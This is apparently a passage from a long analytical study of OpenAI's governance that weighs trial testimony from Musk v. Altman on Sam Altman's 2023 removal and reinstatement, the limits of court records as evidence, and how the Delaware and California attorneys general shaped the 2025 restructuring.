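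The evidence includes one specific safety dispute. Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever put the episode in his memo under a heading about lying, so it reached the directors as one example of dishonesty among many. Toner's statement that there was "no one single cause" is hard to reconcile with the view that this dispute decided the removal, though it may have mattered more than the other examples to a board whose purpose was safety.

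Pressure from outside is not a serious rival for the removal. The staff and investors who made themselves heard all wanted the opposite.

#### Altman's answer

Altman testified live on 12 May. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", criticised how the board had handled his removal, and attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings". He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He described the firing as an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer put former colleagues' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*).

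Altman's answer to the charge of lying deserves to be taken seriously, because Sutskever had left much of the memo unchecked. But it does little to weaken the claim about why the board removed him. If there were misunderstandings, they had still led the directors to doubt his honesty, and the directors would have acted on that doubt just the same. To undermine the causal claim, Altman would have needed evidence that the directors trusted him and removed him for another reason. The word "betrayed" hints at such a reason but does not identify one.

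Good evidence supports Toner and McCauley's explanation that the directors removed Altman mainly because they no longer trusted what he told them. The testimony cannot establish how much each incident contributed.

### Why the board gave way

Sutskever's change of heart does not by itself explain the reversal. After the board removed Altman and Brockman as directors, four members remained, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still have outvoted Sutskever. Something must also have led those three to change their position.

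The threat of mass resignation is the best-supported explanation for the board's reversal. The board had held firm until the Monday. Murati described it in a message as convinced of its decision, and it had hired Shear rather than bring Altman back. It agreed to reinstate him within about two days of the staff letter. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so the reaction was new information to at least one director. In court he said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Murati, who was dealing with the staff, testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also places Altman's return after the employees' protest.

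Reporters disagree about which decision Sutskever was describing when he used the phrase "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Wang connects it with the firing, along with his remark that he did not want OpenAI "to be destroyed". Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* connects it with his call for Altman's return. Observer's reading fits better with his explanation for signing the letter, but the phrase is poor evidence for either decision until someone checks it against the official transcript.

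Microsoft's role is harder to isolate because its offer and the staff letter came within hours of each other. Nadella testified live on 11 May. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Even if his denial is accurate, Microsoft could still have had great influence, because employees' threats to resign are more believable when a rich company has promised them jobs. The offer and the letter probably worked together, and no witness gave a reason to think that either would have been enough alone.

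The messages are stronger evidence that Microsoft was not purely passive in the choice of the new board, since they show it turning down one of D'Angelo's proposals alongside Altman. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further and called Nadella "instrumental" in the reinstatement and in choosing the directors, but he was arguing a case against Microsoft at the time. Fortune had reported in the same week of November 2023 that investors led by Microsoft were pushing for both changes. That report is somewhat better evidence than Toberoff's remark because it predates the lawsuit.

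Sutskever's testimony gives a reason for caution about whether Microsoft's plan to absorb OpenAI's staff influenced him. He testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about the plan. He may have learned of it in time to affect his decision on the Monday, but his stated reason was the danger to OpenAI itself.

Money may also have mattered through a planned share sale. The crisis put the sale at risk, which gave employees who expected to sell shares a reason to sign the letter apart from loyalty to Altman. There is almost no direct evidence that the sale influenced the directors, so it is at most straw-in-the-wind evidence about why they acted as they did. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever in his deposition whether he had worried that Saturday about losing his own equity, and he answered, "I was not concerned." A denial from an interested witness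 is weak evidence, but nobody produced a message or a vote suggesting otherwise.

The remaining possibility is that the directors came to think they had been wrong. Sutskever publicly expressed regret, but he later testified that he regretted the damage to the company. He stood by the memo's description of Altman as his view at the time, and in court he still called Altman's conduct harmful to the mission. He appears to have concluded that the removal did too much damage, without deciding that the reasons for it were false. Toner's remark about letting the company be destroyed suggests that she, at least, began the weekend willing to accept far more damage. There is much less published testimony about what changed the minds of Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley.

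The board found all these pressures harder to resist because it lacked alternatives. The proposed merger with Anthropic had collapsed almost at once. Murati, the board's first choice to run the company, wanted a better explanation from the directors than they had given her. By the time the letter arrived, they had no successor whom the staff would accept. The record therefore supports, with some confidence, the conclusion that the directors gave way because most of the company was about to leave, Microsoft had made leaving easy, and they had nobody else who could hold OpenAI together.

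### What the removal changed

OpenAI's board used its strongest power when it fired Altman, and the decision lasted five days. The firing meets the definition of an intervention because Altman meant to stay and the directors' vote put other people in his job for those days. Few claims about an AI developer's governance body have proof this strong.

The lasting changes were mainly to the board. Only D'Angelo kept his seat through the crisis. Altman returned as chief executive at once but did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed the events for the new directors.

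Nobody in the trial seriously disputed the old board's legal right to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. But the directors could not make the dismissal last, because employees could leave and an investor could hire them, and neither OpenAI's charter nor its bylaws gave the board any power over that.

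No witness described a product that OpenAI withheld, or a safety rule that it changed, because of the removal. The closest case is GPT-4 Turbo, which Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released without a safety review. Murati said she made sure the model went through the internal safety board after finding that Altman and the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, had told her different things. If she is right, an executive had dealt with the problem before the directors voted. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

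Some evidence suggests that OpenAI paid less attention to safety afterwards. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified in court that she worried the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She also said that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, and that it disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. But those decisions came months after the crisis, and Campbell also described a longer shift from research towards commercial products. Her testimony does not show that the previous board would have kept the teams.

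## What court records can and cannot show about a board

Much of what outsiders know about Sam Altman's five-day removal comes from documents and testimony that OpenAI did not choose to publish. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over what its directors wrote and make those directors answer questions about it. But lawsuits are meant to settle legal disputes, so what becomes public depends largely on what the parties want to prove.

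### How a lawsuit opens a boardroom

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents relevant to the claims, including emails, text messages, minutes and private notes. Lawyers then question witnesses in depositions, which can last up to seven hours by default in federal court. Most of this evidence stays with the parties until someone files it with the court or shows it to a jury.

Much of the evidence in Musk's case came out before the trial. Law360 (2026) reported in January that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial. Thousands of pages became public at about that time, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to TechYes (2026). *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required lawyers to publish each admitted exhibit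 by 3 p.m. the same day. The court began streaming live audio on 4 May, about a week after the trial started.

One case can also expose documents to lawyers in another. After Musk's lawyers released parts of OpenAI president Greg Brockman's private journal, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for the journal too. OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy", Law360 reported.

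Stockholders can also use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute to inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, if they show a credible basis for the suspicion. If the company refuses, they can ask a court to order the inspection. Since a 2025 amendment, the right has mainly covered formal records, such as minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers that directors received for them. Emails and texts are much harder to get. An inspection could turn up a recorded vote against a launch date but would probably miss an objection made by telephone. The company can also insist on confidentiality, so the public may learn nothing unless the stockholder later sues.

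Musk relied on ordinary litigation because he had declined to invest in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and sued as a donor. Stockholders in today's OpenAI probably could not use a right to inspect the company's records to get the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no stockholders. Anthropic's stockholders could ask for its board's minutes, but the Trust is a separate legal body with its own records.

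### What stays closed

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so its current leaders decide whether to waive it, and a former director such as Toner cannot. Directors tend to consult lawyers before their riskiest decisions, so the record may be thinnest on the decisions a researcher most needs to understand. Privilege covers the legal advice but not the underlying facts. A lawyer could ask Toner when she heard about a product launch but could not make her repeat what OpenAI's lawyers had told the board about dismissing Altman.

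Sealing seems to have hidden less. Judges can seal trade secrets and personal material, and Gonzalez Rogers told the parties to negotiate over Microsoft's proprietary documents. The Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reports that she also closed one key hearing to the public. But in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she rejected most of the sealing requests she ruled on and let Musk redact only one sentence.

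The same order kept the jury from seeing much that the public can read. The judge excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal, along with the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted or responded to it, because the article was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. She allowed questions about an article that Toner and McCauley had written. She also excluded the California memorandum and Delaware's letter of non-objection to OpenAI's restructuring, because nobody from either attorney general's office was due to testify and face cross-examination. OpenAI's witnesses could tell the jury that negotiations with the two states had taken place, but could not describe the terms or the outcome. The trial's limited coverage of the attorneys general is therefore not evidence that they had little effect.

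Other matters stayed out of the trial record because neither side gained by raising them. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their cases, and Wang reports that the judge warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk's side needed examples of a board that management had misled or ignored. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, described a proposal that had troubled her, a large energy contract with the nuclear fusion company Helion. Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion, which both disclosed, and neither voted. Wang reports Zilis's misgivings but not what the board decided or whether it changed the deal's terms, so a researcher cannot tell from this coverage whether the board intervened.

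Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI had named to chair the SSC in 2024, testified in OpenAI's defence. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he told the jury, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In that coverage, he describes about 200 safety staff and several kinds of safeguard, but no release that his committee delayed or altered. OpenAI's lawyers, unlike Musk's, had a reason to ask for one, because an example of the nonprofit's committee holding back a product would have helped to rebut the charge that the company had abandoned its mission. They apparently offered none, which is slight evidence that they had no good example. Confidentiality or the time limit could also explain this, and the live coverage may have missed an answer that is in the transcript.

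### How far to trust sworn testimony

Perjury in federal court carries up to five years in prison. This threat is most effective against specific lies that a document could expose, and much less effective against vague answers. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether people he did business with would think he had misled them, Altman replied, "I can't answer that for other people," which could not support a perjury charge.

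Cross-examination reveals more when the lawyer can compare a witness's answers with something else. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy repeatedly confronted Zilis with excerpts from her deposition that Eddy thought differed from her testimony. Eddy also brought out that Zilis had voted for the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, the point at which Musk says the other founders "stole the charity". Molo's questioning of Altman was mostly less productive, but KTVU reports one useful answer: "Clearly there was a breakdown of trust between me and the board". Altman and the directors who fired him agree on this and little else, so it is close to certain.

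Private notes written at the time, like the text messages of November 2023, do not depend on later memory. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He told the jury that such entries expressed frustration and were not a plan. The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about money, because he never expected anyone else to read it. But a private note records only what one person was thinking that day, and this one does not show what the board later decided.

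Memory is a weakness in the 2025 depositions because witnesses were describing events two or three years old that they had since read about many times. By October 2025, Sutskever could say only that it was most likely D'Angelo who had asked him for screenshots before the removal. Such gaps matter in process tracing because researchers often use the order of events to choose between explanations.

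Many of the witnesses also had money at stake. Brockman valued his share of OpenAI at nearly $30 billion. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, praised its commitment to safety, then admitted under cross-examination that he too held a large stake. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that it was worth more than $10 million, while KTVU put it at more than $50 million. Both figures can be right, because Musk's lawyer raised the amount in steps, but someone who read only the first report could greatly underestimate Achiam's interest. This is a reason to prefer a transcript to press coverage. On the other side, Musk owned a competitor, and Bay City News reported that his governance expert, David Schizer, estimated he had been paid between $300,000 and $375,000 by then.

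Lawyers also chose which parts of each deposition the jury saw. Lopatto (2026), who reported on the trial for The Verge, estimated that Toner's took about an hour of court time. Musk's side played passages in which McCauley described a board that could not trust its chief executive. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI finished its own case with other passages from McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders thought huge outside investment was necessary. The two selections don't contradict each other, but a person who saw only one would have a very different idea of what McCauley thought had gone wrong from a person who saw only the other.

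### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, Lopatto reports. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Toner had already given this account when she was not under oath. According to Fortune (2024), she said on a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Her deposition repeats the account under penalty of perjury, but both statements come from the same person. Other directors provide better support. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Zilis also criticised the launch without notice to the board, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* attributes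 a similar complaint to McCauley. Each of them could speak first-hand about what management had told her.

"The board" in these accounts must mean the directors outside management, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also had seats. The outside directors did not know about the ChatGPT launch, so any claim that they shaped it fails a basic hoop test. OpenAI's leaders could reply that they saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview, based on technology similar to what the company already sold, and didn't expect it to matter much. That might excuse the lack of notice, but it would not change the finding that the outside directors did not intervene.

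The episode is harder to interpret as evidence of the board's power. If Altman kept quiet because he feared the directors would object, he must have thought their objection could have consequences for him. If it never occurred to him to tell them, he probably considered them irrelevant to product decisions. A message from 2022 explaining his silence could settle the question, but the published accounts of the trial don't describe one. Toner's inference about Altman's motives is consistent with both explanations. The directors did later use the launch as part of the pattern of behaviour for which they removed him.

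### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Despite its name, it was a staff committee, not a governance body, but two disputes about bypassing it reached governance bodies. Toner testified that its methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

The better-documented dispute is over Altman's statement to Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. Murati has first-hand knowledge of what Altman told her, but she relied on Jason Kwon for what the legal department had decided. SarkariForms reports that McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department's position. McCauley's testimony is limited corroboration, because she had read about the episode in Sutskever's memo and may well have been repeating Murati's account.

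Molo claimed that Altman released the model without a safety review, but neither witness went that far. He asked Schizer to assume it was true, and Schizer answered that no board should tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Neither the question nor the answer is evidence that Altman did this. Gonzalez Rogers instructed the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, and Murati contradicted Molo's version when she testified that she made sure the model was reviewed.

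The other dispute concerns a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India before the safety board had approved it. TechCrunch calls the test one of the "red flags" that led the directors to fire Altman. The phrase is the reporter's own, so it is weaker evidence of the directors' reasons than a director's sworn statement would be.

| Claim | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors were not told about ChatGPT's launch | Toner, with similar complaints from McCauley and Zilis | Sworn, first-hand |
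| Altman said the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati | Sworn, first-hand |
| What he said about the legal department was false | Murati and McCauley | Sworn, but partly or wholly second-hand |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Molo | A lawyer's contention, contradicted by Murati |
| The test in India contributed to Altman's removal | TechCrunch | Reported |

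In neither dispute does the published testimony describe OpenAI's directors ordering a review or stopping a release.

### Why the verdict does not settle the matter

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury's verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Two of Musk's claims were filed too late, and a third failed along with one of them (Field, 2026, *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman*). According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the allegations themselves.

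The cut-off dates make the verdict even less informative about the board. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives them as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the relevant date. All three dates precede both the launch of ChatGPT and Altman's removal, so the jurors could reach their verdict without deciding whether Altman had misled his directors. Jurors who thought him a liar might have looked for a way around the time limit, but that is speculation. The verdict was about equally likely whether or not Toner and McCauley were telling the truth (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

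A slower verdict on the merits might have been more useful. Bloomberg Law points out that because the jury was only advisory, the judge could have spent months writing her own report on the facts and the law. In it, she might have said which witnesses she believed. Instead she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, which was about timing.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his claims was a question of fact, according to Reuters' report of the verdict, quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A further complication is that the jury was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts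 technically have "no standing" with a higher court. In the summer of 2026, IBTimes Australia still described Musk's appeal as a promise, though it reported that his company xAI was appealing in a separate trade secrets case. Winning an appeal on timing would revive Musk's claims but would not establish that the former directors' accounts were true.

### The WilmerHale review

Long before the trial, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale after Altman's return to examine the events. The company published a summary of the inquiry in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. The summary attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and said that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. It also said that the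 decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

In some respects WilmerHale was better placed than the jury. It questioned people within months of the events and could consider material that the rules of evidence kept out of the trial. But OpenAI has not published the full findings or the interviews, so outsiders cannot tell how the firm weighed one witness against another. The directors who commissioned the review had also inherited a company that nearly collapsed without Altman, which gave them a reason to want the matter closed.

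Musk asked the judge to exclude the review from the trial, arguing in part that OpenAI had selectively disclosed privileged material. She largely agreed. *Pretrial Order No. 2* allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell the jury that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work. The judge reasoned that testing that claim would have required a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results.

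The summary and the sworn testimony of Toner, McCauley and Altman agree on the main point, that the board had lost trust in Altman. The summary's concession that the board acted within its rights is also credible, because OpenAI was defending Altman and had little reason to make it. The statement about product safety is harder to accept as it stands, since the directors' examples of dishonesty included what Altman had said about a safety review. It may mean only that the directors objected to the dishonesty and did not think the model was dangerous, which would fit their later testimony. WilmerHale's interview notes might show whether the directors told the firm this in early 2024, before anyone was preparing for a trial, but OpenAI decides whether to release them.

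## Signed agreements: how two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

Delaware and California published the terms on which they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, though the jury in Musk's case never saw them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, which cleared the restructuring subject to listed conditions. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI had also published its earlier plans, so anyone can compare them with the terms it accepted. It is harder to establish who caused each change, because the negotiations were private.

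### Three versions of one plan

From 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and owed any profit above the caps to the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to change this arrangement.

In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published on 27 December, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reason was that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors wanted "conventional equity". OpenAI presented the plan as its board's, so the attorneys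 general were checking a governance body that was preparing to give up its own power.

The proposal drew opposition from former employees, competitors and charities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in it. Musk had sued in August 2024, and Meta, a competitor, was urging California to block the conversion, according to The News International. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk's xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. In April a coalition of charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring and move the assets to independent charities. *An Open Letter*, published the same month by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped to organise, urged both attorneys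 general to make OpenAI explain how the plan served its charitable purpose.

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI would still turn the business into a PBC and remove the profit caps. Ten days later, the company's lawyers gave Bonta more detail in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). The final version followed in October. California's memorandum is dated 27 October, and the next day Delaware cleared the transaction and OpenAI completed it.

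| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of PBC directors | No special power for the nonprofit | Nonprofit alone appoints and can remove | Same, but stockholders can also remove some directors |
| What PBC directors must weigh | Mission, other affected people and stockholders | The same three interests | The same three, but only the mission on safety and security |
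| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt releases |
| Directors only on the nonprofit's board | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One at once, a second within a year |
| Duties to the attorneys general | None stated | None stated | Regular meetings and advance notice |
| Profit caps | Replaced by ordinary shares | Removed | Removed |
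| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | To be set with independent advisers | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### Terms that OpenAI had already offered or followed

The Not For Private Gain campaign counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). That is a fair count of the obligations, but it overstates the number of changes because some of the obligations repeat OpenAI's May plan or its existing practice.

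In May, OpenAI's lawyers offered to give the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, along with a right to refuse a sale or a change of mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) specifies that the power over directors comes with a special class of shares, Class N, and that the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including selling the company and rewriting its stated mission.

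This control has two limits. The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets other stockholders remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Giving the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit was not new either. OpenAI's December post had already named OpenAI's mission as the PBC's public benefit, although the campaigners write that OpenAI had not committed to this at the time.

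The SSC's power to halt a release is harder to classify. According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, which would make the term a restatement of existing practice. OpenAI's earlier public documents leave it unclear whether the committee could act alone. In 2024 the company said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release, while the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the board the power to reverse a decision. The memorandum traces the SSC's authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The committee may have had the full power all along, or the attorneys general may have got OpenAI to commit to a broad reading of a vague resolution.

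The restructuring did require one new arrangement, because a committee of the nonprofit now needed legal authority over a separate company with its own board. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send Bonta's office the contract and notify the office before any material change to the committee's authority.

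Several other paragraphs of the memorandum mostly record what was already true or promised. Nonprofit directors owe duties to the mission under Delaware law. OpenAI will "continue" to reduce risks to teenagers. A majority of PBC directors must be independent, as most of OpenAI's board already was. The nonprofit gets access to the PBC's technology and staff, which OpenAI had offered in May, but the memorandum makes the access free and gives the nonprofit's board the final decision on how much it reasonably needs.

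### Terms that first appeared in October

The most important new term limits what PBC directors may consider. In May, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Delaware law would require the directors to balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and of other people the company affects. Under the October terms, the directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Suppose a model is ready, but further tests would delay it by three months and cost $2 billion in sales. Directors who must balance interests could count the lost sales as a reason to skip the tests, but the October terms forbid them from doing so.

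The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, in the article on public benefit, which the company cannot amend without the nonprofit's approval. However, it is narrower than the arrangement it replaced, in which the mission took priority over profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain faults it for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying.

Another new term keeps some directors off the PBC's board. The chair of the SSC, Zico Kolter, may sit only on the nonprofit's board, though he can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives its papers. Within a year, a second director also had to sit only on the nonprofit's board. At closing, everyone else on the nonprofit's board was to sit on both. OpenAI's *Our structure* justifies this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Those directors must take annual training on the different duties they owe to each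 board.

Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must also be available to meet with California Attorney General Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The PBC must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a proposal, at the nonprofit's reasonable expense. The notice period gives the office time to object or go to court before the change takes effect, but does not give it a veto. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object depends on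 OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information.

"New" here means only that OpenAI had not published the term by May. Its lawyers wrote then that "details remain to be determined", so the company may have intended to add some of these terms anyway.

### Why the nonprofit kept control

Between December and May, OpenAI reversed the central feature of its plan. The timing is consistent with the claim that the attorneys general caused the reversal. Jennings had been reviewing the transaction for almost seven months, and OpenAI knew that either official could try to block it.

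OpenAI wrote in May that it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the offices of the two attorneys general. It did not say that the dialogue caused the decision, and it had good reason to be polite because it still needed the offices' clearance. OpenAI would almost certainly have thanked the offices if they had forced the change, but it might well have thanked them anyway. The statement is modest evidence that the offices mattered, since it is perhaps twice as likely if they did as if they did not.

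Jennings's office went further and attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Elected officials like to take credit, and because the two offices worked together, their statements count as one account. That account is still useful because it describes what the offices did before the decision changed.

Musk's takeover offer is the most serious rival explanation. According to Not For Private Gain, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwelcome bid. The sole right to appoint directors is a good defence against a buyer. DW reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified at Musk's trial that the offer surprised him, so the board knew about it. If the *Financial Times* report is right, OpenAI may have been moving away from the December plan three months before it announced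 the change.

Keeping the nonprofit in control also had a financial advantage. A charity that gives up control of a valuable business can expect payment for it, and Musk's offer suggested a very high price. The April petitioners wanted the state to use that offer to value the nonprofit's assets. In reply, OpenAI argued that the offer had "no relevance" because the nonprofit was not giving up control. Management could have found that argument attractive whatever the attorneys general thought.

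Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI, since a judge might have blocked the restructuring, but the trial was still a year away. In April 2025, California had refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf, so its review was not simply an extension of his lawsuit.

The campaigners' letters are better understood as working through the attorneys general than as a separate cause, because the campaigners could not stop the transaction and were asking officials who could. OpenAI credited "civic leaders" on 5 May but told Bonta ten days later that the April petition rested on "serious misconceptions". Jennings had opened her review six months before the April letters, so they cannot have prompted it, though they may have made both officials more willing to insist on changes.

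OpenAI's need for investment explains the ordinary shares and the end of the profit caps. Its lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that the money it did raise depended on changing that structure. This need does not explain why the nonprofit kept control, since nobody has suggested that investors asked for that.

But the investors' behaviour raises doubt about how much OpenAI conceded. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a critical article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment even though the nonprofit had kept its power over directors. Investors apparently cared more about uncapped returns than about who appointed the board. If so, OpenAI gave up something it could do without, and its December plan may have gone further than the company needed.

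The attorneys general were very probably one cause of the May reversal, because OpenAI needed their clearance and both sides describe discussions before the reversal. The evidence does not show that the nonprofit would have lost control without their involvement. Documents from January to April 2025 could settle the matter, particularly a message in which an official told OpenAI that the December plan was unacceptable, or a board paper showing that OpenAI chose special voting rights as a defence against Musk.

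### Where the October conditions came from

The evidence is much stronger for the changes made between May and October. Only an attorney general had a reason to ask for quarterly meetings with his own staff or payment of his experts. OpenAI is unlikely to have volunteered those terms to settle a lawsuit or please an investor. The signed text comes close to a doubly decisive test for these clauses, although they affect how OpenAI makes models less than any of the other clauses do.

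The mission-only rule matters more, and the evidence that the attorneys general brought it about is nearly as good. In May, OpenAI's lawyers were trying to persuade Bonta that the mission would be safe. A rule barring directors from considering profit on safety questions would have helped their argument, but they described the ordinary balancing duty, so OpenAI probably had not yet planned the rule. Jennings's office listed the primacy of the safety mission as one of three aims of her review, and her conditions included the rule.

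OpenAI's own account supports this. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote of OpenAI's discussions with the two offices, "We made several changes as a result of those discussions". OpenAI already had its clearance by then, so it had less need to flatter anyone, though the two offices would continue to supervise it. Taylor did not list the changes, but his statement is explicitly causal, unlike the May announcement.

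None of the rival explanations explains well why the agreement has a rule excluding investors' interests from safety decisions. A takeover defence does not need such a rule, and investors gain nothing from it. The campaigners had sent the attorneys general another critical letter on 12 May, and they say the outcome addressed many of its concerns. They may have suggested the rule, but only the attorneys general could make it a condition of clearance.

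Microsoft also had the power to block the deal and negotiated separate terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These terms were in addition to the attorneys general's conditions and are not a rival explanation for the changes the attorneys general obtained.

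Both sides bargained. Obsolete cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan, but Altman said publicly that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if sued. The memorandum's opening paragraphs praise OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first term keeps the headquarters in the state. Bonta, too, may have accepted less than he would have wanted from a company that could not leave the state.

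### Whether the control is real and the price fair

Much of the argument about the deal depends on what people compare it with. Not For Private Gain calls it a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but also a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control. Both judgements are reasonable. What OpenAI would otherwise have done is the relevant comparison for deciding whether the attorneys general intervened, while the older structure matters more for deciding whether the public came out ahead.

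#### Control

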